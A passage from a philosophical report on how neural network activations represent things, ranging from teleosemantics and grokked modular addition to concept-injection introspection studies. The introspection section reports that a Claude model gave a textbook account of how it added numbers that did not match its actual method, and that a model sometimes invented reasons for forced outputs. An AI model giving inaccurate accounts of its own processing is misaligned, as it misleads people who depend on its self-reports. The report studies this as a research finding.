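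Similarly, suppose a random number generator happens to produce exactly the weights of a trained model. Every probe and intervention would give the same results on both networks, but only the trained model's states would have content. An ordinary copy's states would have content too, because training explains why the copy has those weights.

Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first. He thinks they could acquire it as Swampman dealt with his surroundings and learned from the results. The accidental network could not acquire content this way without further training. But Shea also recognises functions that come from helping a system to persist, so the network's states might acquire content if people kept it running because its answers were useful.

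A defender of teleosemantics can reasonably accept odd results about such unlikely cases. The more practical consequence is that nobody could tell what a state represents from the network alone, however thoroughly they examined it.

### Mistakes as failed predictions

Another reader of Wentworth and Petersen's conversation proposed that a state is wrong when it leads someone to expect the wrong thing. If the woman at the window confidently expects a torch to reveal a horse, and it reveals a cow, she was wrong. If she thinks brown fur and black-and-white patches are equally likely, then perhaps her state means "horse, or cow at night". This account doesn't depend on a state's history, so even Swampman could be wrong about a cow on his first evening. The reader also thought that we can be wrong about things that never affected our ancestors' survival, such as whether a light in the sky is a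 star or a comet. Teleosemantics can allow for some of these cases, because learning, as well as evolution, gives states functions.

To apply the proposal to the captioning network, we could show it a cow at night and check whether later layers make "saddle" and "rider" more likely, as they do for horses, or favour words that suit both animals. If they favoured "saddle" and "rider", that would be evidence that the direction means "horse" and that the network has made a mistake.

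But an expectation can be false only if it is about something, so this account still has to explain what expectations are about. A language model's outputs are predictions about the next token. It is easy to say when such a prediction fails, but that makes it a prediction about text. Petersen raises a related difficulty. A model that writes that the earth is flat is wrong by our standards, but it may be predicting the next words well, so it is not obviously wrong by its own.

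A third reader suggested defining a state's function by the selection it will face in future. The woman's state would be malfunctioning if, say, a friend later pointed out the cow's horns and she stopped making the mistake. But then whether she is wrong now would depend on whether someone later corrects her. And if developers never trained a model again after releasing it, none of its states could be wrong.

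### A test relative to a task

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, shows how researchers could test her three criteria for representation: information, use in a given task, and possible misrepresentation. For the first criterion, she uses mutual information, which measures how much the activation *h* reduces our uncertainty about the property *Z*:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

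H(Z) is the uncertainty before we see the activation, and H(Z | h) is what remains afterwards. If half the nouns in some texts are singular and half plural, H(Z) is 1 bit. Suppose a probe always gives one answer a probability of 90 per cent, and that answer is right 90 per cent of the time. Its average log loss is about 0.47 bits. H(Z | h) can't be greater than this, so the activations carry at least 0.53 bits about grammatical number.

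An activation can also contain what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information from earlier processing, which later layers never access. Harding's second criterion therefore requires an intervention. Suppose the language model BERT correctly prefers "waves" to "wave" when filling the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us". To test whether it uses information about grammatical number, we remove that information from the activation and see whether the two verbs become about equally likely. The edit must not also remove information about which noun is the subject, or the result would be hard to interpret. It should also make number undetectable by every plausible kind of probe, because we don't know how later layers extract the information.

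The third criterion covers failures. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because an activation leads later layers to treat the noun "waltzes" as a verb. Whether this counts as misrepresentation can depend on the cause. If the input is unlike anything the network has dealt with before, its parts may all be working normally, and on some versions of teleosemantics the network would then not have misrepresented anything. The same would presumably be true of the woman who sees a cow in poor light.

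*Representation in large language models* uses a map of Toronto to argue against the third criterion. Someone who reads an accurate map with its compass reversed will reliably get lost, while a driver who uses only the highways will do fine with a map that is wrong about all the other streets. So a map's accuracy alone doesn't explain whether its user succeeds or fails. These examples show that we must also know how someone uses the map, but they don't show that something could be a map without being able to be wrong.

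Harding stipulates the network's task instead of asking what it really is, and she deliberately leaves aside how a model's states could be about the world. This is reasonable for her examples, which concern facts about language, such as whether "waltzes" is a noun. For a fact about the world, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, the content of the model's states may depend on whether its task is to get the capital right or to predict what people write.

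### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) gave the best-known argument that training on text cannot connect a system with the world. In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus listens to the signals and learns which ones tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one islander in place of the other. Its replies are plausible, but it has never seen a coconut and cannot connect the signals for "coconut" with coconuts. Freire, Nahon and colleagues explain in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) that the imitation fails when a good answer depends on circumstances the octopus cannot observe.

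Bender and Koller were asking whether the octopus understands English, but their example raises the same problem for representation. Freire and colleagues point out that Bender and Koller assume that meaning connects words with something outside language. In other theories, a word's meaning is its relations to other words, or its role in inferences such as the one from "it is a dog" to "it is an animal". The octopus could learn many such relations.

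But a role inside a system doesn't by itself connect a state with a particular thing in the world, as Harding notes. A defender of such a theory can extend the roles to include things outside the system, or add a separate account of reference. The weekday loop shows why some addition is needed, since all its internal relations are right but don't determine which point is Monday.

### Capitals, and what people write about them

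Williams asks whether structural resemblance could give text-trained models content about the world. The octopus thought experiment seems most convincing if a system can represent coconuts only through causal contact with them. If structure can also help determine content, a lack of contact might not rule out representing them. One could also argue that the models have indirect contact with coconuts, since coconuts sometimes cause people to write "coconut". Williams sees a serious difficulty with this argument, because people so often write about absent, future or imaginary things.

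Suppose a model's activations for colour words match the arrangement of colours. According to Williams, this could be a coincidence or a by-product: the activations may match patterns in how people use colour words, and those patterns may match the colours. If the match with word use is what helps the model, the match with the colours does not explain its success.

Williams requires evidence that the model exploits the match with colours before accepting that the match matters. Exploiting it would require the model to respond to relations among its activations, and there is some evidence that language models do this. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that, when a model answered a question about the capital of Poland, certain layers added a vector that changed its likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other contexts could change "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia"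 to "Mogadishu". It had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so the mechanism is not simple, but these layers seem to use something like the relation between a country and its capital.

Exploitation also requires that the match help explain the model's success, but it is hard to say what counts as success for a language model. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but most people haven't heard and still write "Warsaw". "Warsaw" is then the wrong answer if the model's task is to name the capital, but the right one if its task is to predict what people write.

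To choose between these tasks, Williams follows Shea and asks which results shaped the model's behaviour. Most language models first learn to predict the next token in text. This training rewards predicting what people tend to write, even when it is false. Many models are then trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide the model's further training. If people prefer accurate answers, the truth of earlier answers helps explain why the model now gives similar ones. Williams concludes that producing truthful answers can be part of the task of models trained this way.

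The distinction seems right, but human feedback rewards answers that people judge accurate. If the raters all thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would favour "Sydney". Developers also train some models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as writing code that runs correctly. Success then depends less on anyone's opinion, though the tasks may have little to do with cities or colours.

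Another complication is that the model's structure for capitals may have formed while it was learning to predict text, and later training might have kept it largely unchanged. This need not be a problem for Williams, because a structure can acquire a new function if selection preserves it for a new reason. Feathers, for example, may have helped animals keep warm before they helped any to fly. But we would need evidence that the later training kept this structure because it led to true answers.

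Williams also thinks that a model trained only to predict text could use structures that match the world. For instance, to imitate someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the real capitals and work out which mistakes that person would probably make. An intermediate state could then be about capitals, even though the model's task is to predict text. Or the model might rely only on which names tend to occur together.

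He proposes an experiment to distinguish these possibilities. Text may link Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra, and Nigeria more often with Lagos than with Abuja. Researchers could edit a model's activations so that their arrangement fits the real capitals more closely, and separately so that it fits these word patterns more closely. If the first edit improves performance more, this suggests that the model uses structure that matches the world. Performance here means how well the model predicts text if it was trained only on prediction, and how often its answers are true if it was trained with human feedback.

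In 2023, Chen and colleagues used probes to find directions for latitude and longitude in two language models, then moved activations for cities towards or away from the correct coordinates. Moving them away made the models much worse at identifying which country a city was in, and moving them closer helped slightly. Williams points out that both models had learned only to predict text, so the researchers should have measured how probable the answers were rather than whether they were true. The researchers also didn't test a rival structure based on word patterns. The results therefore suggest that the models use these directions, but they don't show whether the directions are about places or about how people write about places.

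### Can a world model mean anything by itself?

A more radical response is that no experiment of this kind could show that a model's states have meaning. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who explains meaning by the practice of giving and asking for reasons. If I assert that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, I commit myself to its being in Poland. Others may ask how I know, and they may stop trusting me if I'm wrong. Brandom thinks that words represent things because of their role in this practice.

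Fenoglio also appeals to Wittgenstein's later work, which rejected the picture theory as a general account of meaning. Wittgenstein imagined someone who writes "S" in a diary whenever he has a particular private sensation. Wittgenstein argued that if nobody else could check the writer's use of the sign, nothing would distinguish using it correctly from only seeming to use it correctly. Fenoglio concludes that an internal model of the world is "a representation without a practice", and that adding detail to it brings it no closer to having meaning. People decide whether a language model's answers are correct and are responsible for relying on them.

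The computer scientist Yann LeCun has proposed systems that predict what will happen in the world while ignoring details that don't matter for their task. Someone might argue that such a system has its own standard of relevance, and so has some of what human practices provide. Fenoglio replies that the designers choose the objectives, and so decide which details matter. This is true, but rats didn't choose their need for food either. Even though rats don't ask each other for reasons, a rat that follows a wrong map to the empty arm of a maze still seems to have got something wrong.

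Fenoglio's argument is stronger for language models than for rats, because people supply most of the standards used in training the models. But adults also correct a child's use of words, and we don't conclude that her thoughts have no content until she can correct theirs. Fenoglio would answer that the child comes to take part in the practice, and he leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems a place in it. He holds that no behaviour could show that a system already has one. If so, experiments can neither refute nor support his view, and researchers would still need another term for the difference between a map that leads a network to the right answer and one that leads it to a wrong one.

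One can also accept that language is a social practice and draw a milder conclusion. According to Freire and colleagues, the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod applies Millikan's theory to the words that language models produce. On his account, those words have functions, and models produce them by using a match between their inner states and the world, so the words can be true or false. Freire and colleagues reply that his account, even if right, would not show that the models have mental states. That is fair, but an answer about the capital of Poland could be false without a mind behind it.

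## What identity theories imply for network states

A model that gives the wrong capital for Poland has linked a word to the wrong city, which is possible because words and cities are separate things. Identity theories hold that a symbol or a state of knowledge must nevertheless contain something of its object, which might be the object's form, the object itself or, as in quotation, the thing referred to. Philosophers developed these theories mainly for people. Applying them to activations requires further steps, which are this report's own unless credited to someone else.

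### Adding by rotation

The idea that a representation shares the form of what it represents is most plausible when the thing represented is purely structural, as in addition modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 is 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small one-layer network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it only memorised those answers, but after about 10,000 passes through the training data it also got nearly all the other sums right.

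By then the network was treating numbers as rotations. Suppose it places each number *a* on a circle, *a*/113 of a full turn from the start. It records the position as cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* is 2π/113. To add *a* and *b*, it combines their positions with the angle formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

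It then gives every possible answer *c* a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other answer. For 100 + 20, the rotations add up to one full turn plus 7/113 of another, which ends at the position for 7.

On this circle the wrong answer 8 would score 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer 7, which scores 1. The real network uses five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places apart. If all five count equally, 7 scores 5 in total and 8 scores about −2. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance. Removing all the others improved it slightly.

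The rotations add as the numbers do, because turning by the amount for *a* and then by the amount for *b* always gives the turn for *a* + *b*. The network therefore has the structure of the arithmetic as well as a means of giving its results, whereas a list of sums only describes the arithmetic. The match is not quite exact. On one circle, the two products in the first formula should have equal weights, but the weights are 44.6 and 43.6.

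*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) mentions some networks that add by a method that does not depend on these formulas. These networks lack attention, the mechanism that combines information from different tokens. Rotation also appears outside toy networks. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that three language models represent ordinary numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a line along which the numbers grow, and add by a similar method.

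This is about as good a case of formal identity as we could expect to find. Aristotle said that thinker and object are the same in things without matter, and numbers have no matter. Koons argued that a mental model is reliable if the properties in it are the same ones being investigated. Something close to that explains why the network succeeds on sums that were not in its training data. A horse is a less promising case, because a network might match how horses are related to other animals without having whatever makes a horse a living thing.

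### What a wheel lacks

A wheel with 113 slots has the same structure. If we turn it by 100 slots and then by 20, it stops 7 slots from where it began, for the same reason that the network gets 7. But if the wheel is part of a fairground ride, its positions aren't about numbers or anything else, even though the wheel may represent the arithmetic by exemplifying it, in the older sense of "represent" that Jacobson describes in *Anxiety about the internal*.

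As with the weekday loop, the structure doesn't even determine which slot would be which number. Suppose we relabel every slot with 14 times its old number, modulo 113. Then 100 + 20 = 7 becomes 44 + 54 = 98, which is also true. In all, 112 labellings keep every sum true. The training data doesn't determine the numbering either, since all its sums would remain true if the token "1" meant 14, "2" meant 28, and so on, but people fix it by using "1" to mean one.

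Suppose an engineer takes the wheel off the ride and builds it into an adding machine, with keys that turn it and a printer that prints its final position. If the wheel slips by a slot, the machine prints 8 for 100 + 20, which is the correct answer for 100 + 21. Error requires a target, as Cummins held, and here the keys, the printer and the machine's purpose together supply one.

The same seems true of the network. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the network's method as representing numbers by rotations. This is fair, because later parts of the network use the rotations to produce answers that training had rewarded. The shared structure explains why the method works so well, but not why the rotations are about the sum that someone typed in, since a memorised table would be about that sum too. Anyone who thinks the wheel in the adding machine represents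 nothing should probably say the same of the network, because both meet the exploitation condition in much the same way.

### The object as part of the knowledge

Naive realism holds that when I see a rat, the rat is part of my seeing it. This is a theory of experience, so strictly it applies to a network only if the network has experiences. But we can extend its central idea to knowledge in general, and say that being connected to the rat in front of a camera is part of knowing about that rat.

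If a warehouse robot uses an image network to follow a rat, then on this view the network's activations do the job that the optic nerve does in us. They enable the robot to know the rat, but what it knows is the rat itself, which is not in the activations. A researcher therefore could not find the object of the robot's knowledge among them.

If identity theories are right, two networks could be in exactly the same state and differ in what they know. Suppose one network receives live camera footage of a rat, and an identical network later receives a recording of that footage. Their activations would be the same, but only the first network would be in contact with a rat that is present at the time. No probe or intervention on the activations could reveal this difference, and it would not affect what either network did next. Identity theories may therefore be right about knowledge and still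 be of little use for predicting a network's behaviour.

It is harder to say what a language model would be in contact with. The best candidates are the words in its prompt, which are present for the model to copy or summarise. William James held that what matters is where a thought can lead. If so, a web search could lead a model to a page about Paris, but not to the city itself.

### Who reads the activations?

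The regress and comparison arguments against ideas apply to the claim that a model looks up Paris on its internal map, if this means that the model must inspect its activation to learn where Paris is. Each inspection would require another state to inspect, and an 80-layer network would run out of layers. The model also could not compare its activation with the city itself, because any information it has about the city is in another activation.

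Both arguments work against the claim that models *always* know things by inspecting their own states, but they don't apply to activations that later layers simply compute with.

Identity theories don't apply to an interpreter either. Gurnee and Tegmark had both the activations for place names and the places' coordinates, so they could compare the two. They used the activations as an intermediary to infer what the model had encoded about each place. A doctor similarly uses an X-ray to learn about a bone, but the patient doesn't use the X-ray to walk. So researchers can read activations as vehicles, as long as they don't assume that the model reads them too.

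A model may also sometimes represent its own states, which it normally uses to represent other things. Although the theory that a symbol contains its referent can't be true of a symbol for Paris, it could be true in these cases, because the symbol and the referent could be in the same network.

### Injected concepts

Asking a model about its states is not enough. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59 by estimating the rough size of the sum and separately working out its last digit. When they asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. It had presumably learned that explanation from text written by people.

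Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this difficulty by putting a known state into the model. To get a vector for "bread", he recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other words. He told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On injection trials, he added the vector to the activations at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer.

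An answer counted as a success only if the model said it detected a thought before mentioning the concept, and then identified the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. The publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The same vectors didn't make the model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment.

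The order matters because injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to say "bread", so completing "I am thinking about" with "bread" would not be evidence of introspection. Reporting an injection is different, because the vector for bread has no direct connection with the idea of being injected. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) cites an argument that detection is therefore the strongest existing test against "causal bypassing", in which an injection produces the right report without going through the state that the report describes.

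In another experiment, Lindsey asked the model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but forced its reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually answered no. If he also injected the vector for "bread" while the model processed the sentence, it was more likely to answer yes, and it sometimes invented a reason. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text, but this did not make the answer more trustworthy.

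Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes, through a route inside the network rather than through the model's earlier output. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state *as* one of the model's own. This last condition matters most for whether the report is about the state, but he says his experiments do not show it directly.

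### Replications and criticisms

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Among coherent answers, the rates at each model's best layers were as follows:

| Model | Said it detected an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
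| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75 per cent of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. If detecting an injection involved access to its content, wrong guesses should be related to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and that they name the right concept only because the injection makes them more likely to mention it.

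Their controls also show that the effect is fragile. At many layers, an injection made Qwen just as likely to report that *another* model had received one. Even at one of the better layers, on 29 per cent of trials it reported feeling as though it had hands. It reported an injection more often than that, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain the whole result at that layer.

The models' answers may also understate what is happening inside them. Lederman and Mahowald found that even when the models denied detecting anything, the middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times as strongly as on trials without an injection. The signal faded in the late layers. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports similar fading in three other tests of open models. Macar and colleagues found that detection depends largely on the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

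Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make a more basic criticism in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. In Lindsey's trials, the model's state was unusual exactly when someone had altered its activations, so it could have answered correctly by detecting either. They added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often described these as injections, despite instructions to distinguish the two. This suggests the models were responding to something unusual, and not specifically to altered activations.

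Singh and colleagues add that even perfectly accurate reports would not show that a network represents its activations as its own states. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever an activation was unusually long. The activation would cause an accurate report, but the rule would not represent the activation as its own state, just as a smoke alarm does not represent itself as containing smoke.

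Training can improve performance on introspection tasks. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to name injected concepts absent from its training. But training may give a model a new mechanism instead of revealing one it already had. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) says its results leave open whether models without such training have privileged access, meaning access to their own states that an outside model could not match. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for such access mixed.

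### Words a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the states that a model can report. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they found the direction in activation space that makes the model more likely to say that word, immediately or later. They averaged the effect over 1,000 texts so that each direction reflects a general readiness to say the word rather than the context of one sentence. Only a few of these directions are strongly active at any moment, and the researchers call the space of such combinations the J-space.

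When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, the direction for "soccer" was active before the answer appeared. Replacing it with the direction for "rugby" changed the answer to "Rugby". This is good evidence that the direction causally affects the answer, though the effect is unsurprising because the researchers had picked the directions for their effect on words.

In a more informative test, the researchers took vectors for whole concepts, made in the same way as Lindsey's, and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the vector's variance. Yet when they swapped one concept for another using only this part, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers on 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they used the remainder, scaled to the same size. When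 they also kept the relevant J-space activity at its original level, the remainder had no effect on the answer.

A model can also use information without having it in this form. When Gurnee and colleagues asked a model for the next word of a passage that called for an adjective, it supplied one, but the word "adjective" was not among the active words. "Adjective" did appear there when they asked what part of speech the next word would be.

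Some of the active words seem to be about the model's own activity. When a model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the J-space contained "thinking" and "focused" as well as "orange". "Thinking" and "focused" are the most suggestive signs that one of the model's states represents another, but they could reflect the instruction more than any monitoring of what the model was doing.

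### Does the report contain the state?

On Balog's account of phenomenal concepts, a person thinking about a present pain uses the pain itself as part of the thought. When a model prints "I detect a thought about bread", the words contain no activation, but the internal state that produces them would be similar to Balog's case if it used the injected vector to refer to that same vector, as a word in quotation marks refers to itself.

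Lindsey added the vector to the activations throughout the answer, so in one sense the state that produces the report contains the vector, as one term in a sum. But this test of containment is too weak, because any vector passes it. The activation (3, 4), for example, is the sum of (3, 0) and (0, 4), and also of (1, 1) and (2, 3). Even if one way of dividing up the activation is privileged, containment does not by itself explain reference, as Balog accepts. It also matters whether the network uses the vector to refer to that same vector.

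An experiment could test this by changing the injected state after the network has registered that something is there. Researchers could replace "bread" with "volcano" everywhere the network could still retrieve it, but keep the signal that an injection had occurred. A report that contained the state should switch to "volcano", just as a quotation refers to a different word if we change the word inside the marks. If "bread" had merely caused the report, the report could still name bread, because "bread" would have had its effect before the replacement.

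A switch would not be conclusive, since injecting "volcano" makes a model more likely to say "volcano" whether or not it is introspecting. The researchers would therefore also need to test states that no word names. English speakers can quote a Hungarian word they don't understand and recognise it when it comes up again. Similarly, a model with something like quotation should be able to say when the same vector has been injected twice, even if the vector is random and corresponds to no word. The researchers would have to rule out that the model was comparing the vectors' effects on its text.

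Existing results count against containment, though not decisively. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, Qwen's answers became much less likely to mention the concept, but its detection rate did not fall in the same way. The report that *something* is there therefore seems to be an effect of the injection that can persist after the injection stops. It resembles the traveller's thought about whatever is in the stranger's suitcase. A model that outputs "apple" when the injected concept is bread plainly isn't quoting its state.

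Lindsey's results with random vectors also give containment little support. Even when these vectors were injected at high strength, the model reported an injection on only 9 of 100 trials. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the J-space puts content from elsewhere in the network into verbal form instead of pointing to it, which makes a report more like a translation than a quotation. A defender of containment could reply that the small J-space part is the state the model reports, but then the report leaves out most of what we called the model's representation of bread.

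### Why neither answer shows experience

Balog's theory is about how people think about experiences, not what makes a state an experience. So even if the experiment showed that a model's reports contain the states they are about, that would give us no reason to think the injected vector became an experience when the model reported it.

If the state only causes the report, the case is no better, because a smoke alarm's sound also depends causally on a state inside the alarm. Some philosophers hold that a state becomes conscious when the same mind represents it, and others hold that it becomes conscious when many brain processes can use it. On either theory, these experiments could be relevant evidence, but they would support a claim about experience only in combination with that theory, which is disputed. Lindsey says that his results do not directly bear on whether models have subjective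 experience, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the functions they studied are connected with it.

Failing these experiments would not show that a model lacks experience, either. They test whether a model can represent and report its own states, and a being could have experiences without that ability. A dog, for example, can presumably be in pain without being able to report it or think about it as pain.
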